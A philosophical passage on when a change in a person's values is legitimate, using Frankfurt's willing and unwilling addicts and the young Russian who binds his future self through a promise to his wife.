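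Frankfurt's unwilling addict still has the same values but has lost some of his power to act on them. The willing addict has come to value the drug, and to judge that change we need to know how it happened. If he weighed the drug's pleasures against its costs and chose it while he could still have given it up, the change may be legitimate, however foolish. More often, craving comes first, and he then finds reasons for what he can no longer stop doing. He may have chosen every early dose freely, but each one left him less able to refuse the next.

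A change in values can be legitimate even if it can't be reversed. Most mothers couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, but they can still notice that they are being unfair to other people's children, or that they have neglected their friends, and do something about it. So the test should be whether a person can still judge and correct how they act on a new value.

The young Russian could have used this distinction when he drew up his document. He feared that comfort and the company of other landowners would wear away his ideals, and he was right to guard against that. But over twenty years he might also learn something, for example that moneylenders had taken the land from peasants on a neighbouring estate within a few years of their receiving it. He would still want the same things for the peasants, but would now have a reason to put the land in a trust instead of handing it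 over. As he worded the promise, his wife would have to refuse him whether he had lost his ideals or learned something new. He could have asked her to refuse unless he brought her a reason he would have listened to at twenty-five.
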